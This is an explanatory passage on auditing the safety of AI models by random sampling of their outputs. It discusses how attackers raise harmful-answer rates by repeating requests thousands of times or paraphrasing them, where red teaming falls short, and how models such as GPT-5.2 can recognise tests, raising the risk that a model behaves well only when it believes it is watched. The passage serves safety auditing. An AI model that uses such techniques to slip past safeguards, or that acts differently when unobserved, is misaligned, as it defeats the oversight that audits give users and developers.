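Suppose one request in a million comes from someone who has found an attack that works half the time. These requests add only one failure per 2 million outputs, so the lot can still meet a limit of one failure per million. A random sample of 3 million outputs would include about three responses to the attacker's requests.

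Attackers can also repeat a request until it succeeds. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several small open models, without trying to get around the safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most predictable reply to each request, only 1.6% got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 varied replies to each, 74% got at least one. For Phi-4, another open model, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%. A request that succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts, which a simple script can make.

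Rewording can help an attacker even more. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective paraphrase raised Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%. An auditor who tested only the original wording would have thought the model almost perfectly safe.

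Developers therefore also use red teaming, in which testers deliberately search for prompts that cause failures. Jones and colleagues note that this search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss ones that do matter if testers try the wrong kinds of prompts.

Acceptance sampling can still help if the unit is a whole attack instead of a single output. An auditor could give 59 testers a week each to obtain a forbidden answer. If they work independently and all fail, the zero-defect rule supports the conclusion that fewer than 5% of such attempts would succeed. That conclusion covers only attackers with similar skill, time and tools, and it stops being useful once someone publishes a method that works, because every later attacker can copy it.

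### Outputs that the model couldn't know would be checked

Sampling past outputs has an advantage over using special test prompts because the model can't predict which outputs an auditor will draw. A model that can recognise a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations.

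If the auditor draws the random seed after the log is frozen, nothing in a conversation can reveal whether it will be in the sample. To avoid detection, a model would have to behave well in all its outputs or misbehave very rarely. If it misbehaved once in 100,000 outputs, a sample of 628 would have a 99.4% chance of containing no bad outputs, but a lot of 100 million would contain about 1,000.
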